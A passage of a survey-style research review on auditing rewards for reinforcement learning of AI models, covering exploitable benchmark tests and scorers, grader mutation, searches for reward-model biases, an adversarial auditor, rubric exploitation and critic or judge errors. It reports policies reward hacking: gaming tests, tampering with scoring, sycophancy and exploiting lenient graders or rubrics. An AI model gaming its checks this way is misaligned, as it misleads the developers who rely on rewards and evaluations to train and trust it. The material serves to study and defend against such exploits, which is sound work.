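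Rajan also audited passing solutions to DeepSWE and reported a very different figure, 0.9%. The initial results were similar to the other audit's, with 542 of Rajan's 1,344 solutions (40%) giving a different answer on a requirement stated in the instructions. But two model reviewers agreed that only 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 uncertain. The audits covered different models and attempts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from how strict the final review is. Running code can show that two programs behave differently, but a reviewer has to decide whether the difference matters. Neither audit has human labels that would show which audit's final review is more accurate.

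### Why leaderboard scores can't validate an audit

Leaderboards seem to offer an independent check. If some tasks reward wrong solutions, models should pass them more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Rajan tested this on 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks flagged in Sonnet 5.5's first run than on unflagged tasks of similar difficulty, and it was higher for 130 of the 134 submissions.

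But an attacker can flag a task only if it gets some patch to pass, so tasks that are very hard, or whose tests reject everything, are never flagged. Sonnet 5.5 got at least one patch to pass on 32 tasks, whether by solving the task or exploiting its tests, and flagging all 32 produced almost the same gap, 27.1 points. When Rajan drew random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass, matched for difficulty, 9% had a gap at least as large as that of the flagged tasks. The gap therefore mostly reflects which tasks the attacker can pass. After three attacker runs were combined, only 1.4% of random sets matched the gap for tasks hackable in at least two runs, which suggests that weak tests have a real but modest effect.

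Having many submissions doesn't help much either, because they all cover the same 49 tasks. A few unusually easy tasks among the 49 would raise the gap for nearly every model.

The check can be misleading. Sonnet 4's list of tasks looked better on the leaderboard before Rajan removed its known mistakes. The unchecked list of 14 tasks had a gap of 14.1 points, which fell to 7.6 points after Rajan removed the three tasks that passed only with the correct fix.

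### Holes in the scoring system

The attacks so far exploited the tests of one task at a time. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the software that runs the tests and records the score. Their system, BenchJack, maps how a benchmark's scoring works, scans it for eight classes of flaw, and builds an exploit. The exploit must go through the official scoring process and may use only information and actions available to an agent taking the benchmark. Typically, the agent and the scorer share an environment, the agent can access the answers, or the scorer relies on results that the agent can alter.

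BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Not all 219 flaws are exploitable on their own, but the working exploits are strong evidence because the benchmarks' own scorers accepted them. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified is one of the nine, so its hackable share is 22%, 58% or nearly 100%, depending on the attacker and on whether the attack may touch the scoring system. Developers need to search separately for weak tests and for ways to tamper with the scoring, because even thousands of better tests won't help if the agent can change the recorded result, and a well-isolated scorer will still reward a special case that the tests don't catch.

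Even a trivial program can exploit some flawed tests. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments, including one for building an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. In that environment, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. A developer can catch this kind of flaw by checking that a few trivial programs, such as one that does nothing and one that always gives the same answer, earn almost nothing.

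### Altering a correct answer

Attackers look for shortcuts, so they have little reason to try an answer that is nearly right. Many attacks can therefore fail to reveal that a grader's tolerance is too loose. Grader mutation checks for this flaw by making the reference solution's output wrong in a known way and running the grader on the result. It doesn't require a language model.

Rajan applied 780 such changes to 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where the answers are scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. The changes included scaling the numbers, adding noise and shuffling rows. Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong output. Four graders accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond the stated precision, including a map with all its values 34% too high. Another checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it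 gave full reward even when a change replaced the locations of the best results with "not a number".

An attacking agent given up to an hour per task had scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with loose graders. Simple one-off attacks had missed all five. A developer who relied on attacks alone would have thought these graders were sound.

Mutation can also reveal graders that are too strict, if the developer includes changes that should make no difference. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that, after calibration, its graders rejected all 28,808 wrong outputs and accepted all 7,065 valid ones, including three-dimensional shapes with their faces listed in a different order. For numerical answers, the graders accepted errors of 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected errors of 1.01 times the tolerance. This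 shows that the tolerance works as configured, but a scientist still has to decide whether it is the right one. Mutation also produces only variants close to one known answer, so it would not find a program that special-cases the tested inputs.

### Letting the policy find the holes

According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's developers used a "hack agent" before a large training run to search the prepared environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. They fixed what it found and ran it again, repeating this until it found no more exploits. They kept auditing during training because a changing policy may discover shortcuts that the hack agent missed.

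Zarov and colleagues' experience supports that caution. They too audited their environments before training, but then made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. They concluded that "the policy is the most thorough auditor" after first noticing many kinds of exploit in its attempts rather than in code review.

An audit of the grader alone also can't show which flaw a policy will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language models that grade mathematics answers. For each kind of bad answer, they multiplied how often the policy produces it at the start of training by how often the grader accepts it. Suppose a policy makes 256 attempts per training step. A bad answer that appears in 2% of attempts and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 1.2,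 so training will probably reinforce the first one sooner. In the 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit the grader, this product identified the first exploit every time, while the acceptance rate alone identified it in six. The researchers had first taught the policy to produce the bad answers occasionally, and they didn't study test suites, but the same reasoning applies to any grader. Auditors can therefore learn more from attacks by the policy itself than from attacks by an unrelated model, which may favour other shortcuts.

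In a rehearsal run, the developer trains a copy of the policy with a prompt that tells it to exploit any flaw it notices and to write a fixed label, such as "CHEAT", with an explanation each time. Training still rewards the exploits, but the developer can find them by searching for the label. The developer checks which ones are real, fixes the environment, and then trains the policy from the start with an ordinary prompt. The method has had little testing. It should work best for exploits that the model has to reason about explicitly, such as altering a test. It may miss habits the model already has, such as flattering users, because the model can earn reward for them without writing the label.

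## Can a critic find faults in learned reward models and written rubrics?

An auditor of a programming task can run a suspicious solution alongside a reference solution. Medical advice, essays and conversation usually have no reference solution, and their grader is a neural network.

A reward model is typically a language model that developers have changed to output a single number and trained on pairs of responses until the ones people preferred score higher. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B:

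P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The model's learning is spread over billions of numerical weights, so a critic can't find a fault by looking for a line of code with a wrong sign. It has to infer what the model rewards from the scores.

A rubric is a readable list of weighted criteria. A model called the verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last earns 0.7. The flaw can be in the criteria or in how the verifier applies them.

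### Searching a reward model for biases

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, audited Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a standard test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that it averaged 92.8% on a test of judging substance despite differences in style.

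The search covers one topic at a time, such as opinions on political figures:

1. A language model writes user prompts on the topic, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. The researchers reverse the scores, so the model looks for faults in answers that actually earned high rewards.
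3. A rewriting model adds each feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but the judge chooses the altered version less than half the time.
5. The search keeps the most promising features, asks for four variations of each, and tests again, for five rounds of testing in total.
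6. The survivors go through a check on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and features that people wouldn't find undesirable.

Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, reached a final test on unseen prompts, and ten passed. The table shows four of those ten, with ranges across the three rewriting models.

| Feature added to the answer | Change in reward | Judge chose the altered version |
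|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official about a made-up event | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8% to 18% |
| Claim that the assistant "continuously learns" | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11% to 12% |
| Advice to a conspiracy believer to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17% to 26% |

A change of about 1.2 means the reward model in effect predicts that three in four people would prefer the answer with triple spaces. The quotation result led the researchers to write and test a broader feature themselves. Adding specific, false details about events that never happened raised the reward by 2.5, but the judge chose the answers with those details only 16% of the time. So the critic had found a special case of a wider bias towards hallucinated content.

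The effect of triple spaces ranged from +2.4 on conspiracy theories to −3.7 on workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics was about +0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics would probably have missed the effect.

The choice of rewriting model can also distort the audit's results. When users asked for TikTok ideas, long-winded bullet points raised the reward by 6.4 when one model did the rewriting, but by only 0.3 and 1.0 when the other two did. The first model, the only one used during the search, had probably changed something else as well.

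### Known biases and flat search

To check their measurements, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested seven formatting habits from earlier work. Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold text on a broad mix of prompts, and both bold text and lists when users asked for how-to guides. These results roughly match the earlier findings, but the researchers supplied the habits, so the check doesn't test whether the critic can think of them.

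In one test, researchers added an artificial bonus for headings, lists or openings such as "Sure". The language model could name the rewarded feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many lacked it. The success rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials.

None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the critic had to find that bias by varying other ideas. It started from a typo in one answer and proposed "spelling errors", then "repeated words", "extra spacing" and finally "triple spaces". The reward model penalized spelling errors and repeated words.

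The researchers also compared repeated search with flat best-of-N search, which proposes all its candidates before testing any. Each method tested 320 candidates per topic. Repeated search with five rounds gave the best results, followed by three rounds and then flat search. The trends were fairly consistent across the six topics that produced any biases. But they ran each method only once, so the advantage of repeated search is still uncertain.

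*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in five other strong reward models, with biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence, particular models' styles and the order of answers. But a policy that never writes triple spaces won't learn to exploit a bias towards them.

### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two systems against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small network that learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers. It reads the reward model's activations (the numbers the model computes just before its final score) rather than the text.

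The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred, checked against a measure of success for the task. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so when the system picks examples of exploits, it favours answers that score higher than the one people preferred and whose activations differ from those of the rejected answer in an unusual direction. The Hacker earns extra reward for fooling the Auditor, which keeps learning from the exploits it missed.

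The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

gated reward = reward × p^γ,

where p is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. The exponent γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the best value was 2 for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and length, and 3 for code. In a test on high-scoring answers, p averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%.

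The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Solutions that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
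| Solved, on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The "retrained" column shows results for a reward model corrected with the same Hacker's answers, so better examples alone don't explain the Auditor's further improvement. But even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as it did before training.

### When the Auditor is wrong

If the Auditor mistakes a genuine answer for an exploit, the answer loses most of its reward. With p = 0.3 and γ = 2, it keeps 9%. An exploit keeps most of its reward if the Auditor mistakes it for a genuine answer. The Auditor isn't updated during this stage, so it can't learn from either mistake. Beigi and colleagues argue that training against the Hacker makes the Auditor robust enough. A larger γ suppresses more exploits, but past a certain point it also takes too much reward from genuine answers.

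They report error rates of 4.4% to 8.6%, which may be too optimistic. In another test, the Auditor gave a random genuine answer a higher p than a random exploit 82% of the time. The reported error rates imply at least 85% in every domain (0.932 × 0.914 in the worst one), so the two tests must have used different examples.

Even a low error rate can leave many exploits rewarded when genuine answers are rare. Among the high-scoring code answers that the researchers plotted, 303 were exploits and two were genuine. If the Auditor missed 5% of the exploits, about 15 would keep their reward.

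An Auditor trained on sycophancy also worked fairly well on length, and one trained on length worked fairly well on sycophancy. When it was trained on either of these and tested on code, or trained on code and tested on either, it ranked genuine answers above exploits only 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore provides little protection against exploits very different from those it was trained on. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which outside auditors often don't have.

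### Attacking a rubric before training

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics that language models write. In each of the benchmark's 169 tasks, the question calls for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task has a "certificate" listing what an honest answer must include and what it may not claim.

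A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an attack, which is an answer meant to get the highest score. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score the attack and a prepared honest answer. Claude Opus 5 also serves as the "oracle", which checks the attack against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attack violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

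One question requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain results for hospital patients. One rubric criterion gave full marks for "0.0%", as if no trials meant no chance of an effect. An attack that answered 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

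Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, and the attacker exploited between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4 mini) of each model's rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written from the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so better rubrics are possible, although the oracle used the same certificates. A crude rubric that only rewarded decisive answers was exploited 64% of the time, less often than the rubrics from seven of the 11 models. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claim to make.

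They also told three models to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming. Exploitation on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. With one rubric per task, chance could explain the first two drops, and the evidence for the third is weak after allowing for three comparisons. So a general warning doesn't replace attacking the finished rubric.

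A rubric that fails under attack can still be useful for choosing among a few answers. In a small test on 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers per task without seeing the rubric. In the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the rubric always gave the top score to an honest one. This may not hold in reinforcement learning, which samples far more than five answers.

### Rubric exploitation during training

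In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. As the verifier, they used either GPT-4o mini, which is cheap but often wrong, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, three stronger models from different companies rechecked the criteria. The researchers then calculated the "exploitation rate", the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three models rejected.

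| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The errors were split fairly evenly among three kinds. A verifier counted a criterion with several requirements as met when the answer met only some of them, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The proportions were similar for both verifiers.

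A better verifier didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

A likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. An earlier paper, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), recommended including negative criteria for common or serious errors and giving factual correctness more weight than style. But when a language model sorted 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. The researchers did this count to explain their results, but a critic could do it before training, and could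 also split criteria that combine several requirements.

Vague criteria are harder to judge by reading, because their effect depends on the verifier. Missing criteria are harder still, because the critic has to imagine how an answer could be bad. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a prompt that has a model build a list of rubric faults from earlier critiques. The list includes ambiguous criteria and missing edge cases, with passing and failing examples of each, which gives a critic specific faults to look for. To measure how many faults the critic catches, a developer would have to remove criteria from sound rubrics or make them vague, then count how many of those changes the critic reports. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues ran that test.

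### What counts as ground truth

| Study | What decides that a reward is wrong |
|---|---|
| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the unaltered answer, followed by a human check of the surviving features |
| Beigi and colleagues | Known correct answers for sycophancy, reference summaries for length, held-out tests and GPT-4's labels for code |
| Qin and colleagues | A written certificate, as interpreted by Claude Opus 5 |
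| Mahmoud and colleagues | Three models unanimously reject a credited criterion, or prefer the other answer without a rubric |

The sycophancy answers and held-out tests are closest to a reference solution. The other standards depend on a model's judgement, and the choice of model can change the results a great deal. One of the *ImpossibleRubrics* researchers rated 40 answers without seeing the oracle's verdicts and agreed with it on 38. But when the team changed only the oracle, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has established which oracle was most accurate, so the benchmark's percentages are less reliable than the finding that some rubrics reward false claims.

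*RewardExplainer* (2026) relies on people instead. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagreed with a human preference and if editing the answers confirms the explanation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. It checks whether the gap between them grows during training, not how large it is, because a constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow.

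Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. This let them measure exactly how much reward came from the planted bias, but not how much came from biases the judge already had.

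## Why do critics approve flawed rewards?

Some critics approve a flawed reward because they reason badly, and a stronger model may reason better. Others approve it because they lack information they can't infer, such as a requirement that nobody wrote down, which a stronger model can't recover either.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose the task description for the walking agent is "reach the goal", and the reward includes a bonus for every step. An agent that wanders for 99 steps before stepping onto the goal satisfies the description. A critic may guess that the designer wanted a short route, but it can't cite anything in the description to show that the reward is flawed. If it flagged every reward that might conflict with a designer's unstated preferences, it would wrongly flag many sound ones.

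This may be why the audits of SWE-Bench Pro found most of the contradictions but only a third of the omissions. Biyani and Dvijotham report a similar gap for SpecGuard, which certified 55% of planted conflicts when the instructions covered the disputed behaviour and 32% when they did not.

Longer reasoning may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper judges called decision models. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The human raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubrics, but overly literal reading, shared training habits or disagreement among the raters could also explain the shared errors, and the data can't separate these causes. The judges tended to grade more harshly than people, so the result is evidence of shared error, not of leniency.

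### Mistakes that the author and the critic share

A critic that misreads a task the same way as the reward's author will find the reward correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A strong critic from another company is therefore less independent of the reward's author than it seems.

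Kim and colleagues also tried using one model as the judge, with its answers replacing the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The test used quiz questions rather than reward functions, and some of the agreement on answers marked wrong may come from mistakes in the official key.

Shared errors limit what a second critic can add. If two critics each miss 40% of flawed tasks, both miss only 16% when their errors are independent, but 40% when they miss the same tasks. Looking for contradictions doesn't solve this either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, but a consistent error shared by several models leaves no contradiction. Suppose every critic reads the number for "turn left" as a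 direction of travel, as some generated reward functions did. The critics will agree with one another and with the reward's author, and the developer will have to consult the environment's documentation or run the code to find the mistake.

### Code that looks right

A critic that doesn't run code has to judge it by reading it. An exploratory test in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured how well this works on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Judges scored correct programs and wrong ones that had passed the exercises' usual tests. The table gives the chance that a judge scores a random correct program above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

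| Judge | Wrong programs by a small model | Wrong programs by the judge itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Both judges were much worse at recognizing their own mistakes than those of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The two sets of mistakes came from different programs, so this gap alone doesn't show favouritism. When each judge also assessed the other's programs, all four combinations of judge and author scored between 0.59 and 0.64. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, the other judge scored 0.025 lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, with an uncertainty range from 0.090 lower to 0.040 higher. It is therefore unclear whether judges are worse on their own work. More likely, the scores are low because capable models make mistakes that look plausible to any reader.

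The test covers two models and one set of exercises, so it doesn't show how frontier models behave in general. About 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's wrong programs and 78% of MiMo-v2.5-Pro's were for exercises with no correct program in the sample, so the scores may partly reflect how well the judges recognize exercises with weak tests. The judges also read solutions rather than graders. If a capable model writes the reward code, though, its mistakes may be just as hard to spot by reading.

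### Can a model correct its own work?

In many systems, the same model writes a reward and then reviews it. Research on self-correction, most of it about answers to questions, helps explain when this review can work.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, criticize their answers and try again. In one version the models worked unaided, and in the other the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as a model was right. The table gives accuracy in percent.

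| Model and questions | First answer | After two unaided reviews | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Unaided review made every result worse because the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Stopping at a correct answer prevents this but requires already knowing the answer. Huang and colleagues also found that some of the gains reported for self-correction came from poor first prompts. On a writing task, a clearer first prompt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that refining reward code had no reliable advantage once the first prompt included the list of common mistakes.

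Newer models do better, especially when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answers wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100% on SAT but only from 84.0% to 85.1% on the reasoning questions.

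Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have had practice at revising their work. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently over repeated revisions, with diminishing returns. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning. Every model corrected some of them, but only R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. QwQ, another reasoning model, often didn't start checking itself when the planted text was in an unfamiliar style.

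High accuracy doesn't guarantee good self-correction. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model corrected 29.1%. A model that is right 94% of the time makes few errors, and they are probably the hardest to correct. When GPT-3.5 and the Claude model were given their own guesses about where the error was, their correction rates fell to 15.5% and 12.8%.

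Some failures have little to do with ability. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The "blind spot" is the share of accuracy a model loses when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. A model with that blind spot would fall from 80% accuracy to 28.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that almost never include a correction, whereas examples written by reasoning models contain many.

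This suggests presenting a reward to a critic as someone else's work, but the benefit may be small for real mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A critic's training can also make it too ready to approve. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model answers a question, a critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. When training rewarded the critic only for the accuracy of the revised answer, the critic became too cautious, preserving right answers but doing little to get wrong ones fixed. When the reward favoured turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic encouraged changes to right answers too. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. This method also requires known answers,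 but only during training.

### Correcting an answer and correcting the standard

In these experiments, the standard is set independently of the model. A sum has a right answer, and the SAT formula is in the prompt. A reward reviewer has to judge whether the standard itself is right, and a model can be very good at meeting a standard but fail to detect that it is the wrong one.

Outside feedback can even make an answer worse. In the altered Django task, the instructions require "0001" for the year 1, but the test requires "001". A model that first writes "0001" will see the test fail, and it may then change its program to write "001", which raises its score but violates the instructions.

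When one model writes both the reward function and the measure of success, as in LEARN-Opt, it can get both wrong if it misunderstands the task. More rounds of feedback won't fix the reward, because every round uses the same faulty measure. The feedback has to come from a separate source, such as a person who watches the trained robot.

Stav and colleagues' results are encouraging for checks that someone has already written down, such as whether any loop in a reward machine has a positive total reward. They don't show that a model can tell whether those are the right checks.

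### Do judges favour their own work?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests, and checked the answers by running the programs. Most models were more likely to wrongly say that a failing program would pass if they had written it than if an unrelated model had. The largest ratio between these two error rates was about 20, for GPT-5. But GPT-5 answered correctly on about 97% of all tests, so the ratio compares low error rates, which could be, for example, 10% and 0.5%. In a separate test of following instructions, a vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

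GPT-5's few failures may be hard for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after allowing for difficulty, but other work suggests that difficulty explains much of what earlier studies measured. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced a judge's poor answer with an equally poor answer to the same question from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was not favouring itself. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own worse answer 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it preferred another model's. Across the earlier experiments that the paper repeated, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

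Labels can affect scores even when the work gives no sign of its author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list, so the judges saw no model's writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings at two neighbouring points on the scale. The researchers then labelled some choices "your own selection" and others as another model's. Scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 for choices labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 for those labelled as another model's, whichever model had made the choice.

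The size of the bias also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers. One GPT judge, Terra, scored its own answers lower than outside judges did but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, telling DeepSeek-V4-Pro who had written a program made it relatively harsher when the program really was its own, while telling MiMo-v2.5-Pro had no detectable effect.

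The evidence that critics generally prefer their own work is mixed, and errors that a critic shares with the reward's author look like the bigger problem. Hiding the author's identity is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but it won't help a critic detect a mistake it would have made itself.

### Verdicts without enough evidence

A critic can also approve a flawed task because it gives a verdict when it should abstain. The ordinary judge that Biyani and Dvijotham tested never abstained on a flawed task, but SpecGuard often did.

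Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, 200 of them flawed. The judge missed 39.8% of planted conflicts and raised false alarms on 2.3% of sound tasks, so at those rates it would clear about 80 flawed tasks and 780 sound ones. If the developer also holds back SpecGuard's inconclusive cases, SpecGuard clears 8.1% of flawed tasks and about 76% of sound ones, which would be about 16 flawed tasks and 610 sound ones.

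| Result | Judge | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks cleared | 80 | 16 |
| Sound tasks cleared | 782 | 608 |
| All tasks cleared | 862 | 624 |
| Flawed share of cleared tasks | 9% | 2.6% |
| Sound tasks held back | 18 | 192 |

The judge's approval reduces the share of flawed tasks from 20% to 9%. SpecGuard reduces it much further, but the developer has to discard or recheck 192 sound tasks.

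The 20% flaw rate is an assumption. If 5% of the tasks were flawed, flaws would remain in about 2.1% of the tasks the judge cleared and 0.6% of those SpecGuard cleared. The miss rates come from planted conflicts, and real flaws may be harder to spot. If 20% of the tasks were flawed and the judge missed 70% of those, 140 of the 922 tasks it cleared would be flawed, or about 15%.

The share of tasks that a judge approves is also a poor estimate of the share that are sound. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula, which in this example becomes

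share approved = 0.8 × 0.977 + 0.2 × 0.398 ≈ 0.86.

The judge approves 86% of the tasks although only 80% are sound. A developer can correct for this only by estimating the judge's error rates on tasks with trusted labels.

### How much labelling a judge saves

A standard way to correct for a judge's errors is to take its average verdict on many tasks and adjust it by its average error on a small labelled sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. If an accurate estimate takes 1,000 labelled cases without the judge, an equally accurate one takes at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge gives.

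The number of labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction ρ². The judge in the example is right about 90% of tasks, more than the 80% that the tasks' authors got right, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply to it. But ρ² is about 0.45, so even this judge would save less than half of the labels.

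High agreement with the truth doesn't remove the need for labels either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can still overstate or understate the average score by up to ten percentage points.

The theorem is about estimating an average, such as the share of sound tasks in a collection, and doesn't limit how useful a critic can be at finding individual flaws. A critic can save a developer a great deal of work by pointing to a particular line and describing an input that breaks it. The developer can run that input to check the criticism, but an approval comes with no comparable test to run.

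## Are the fixes that critics propose correct?

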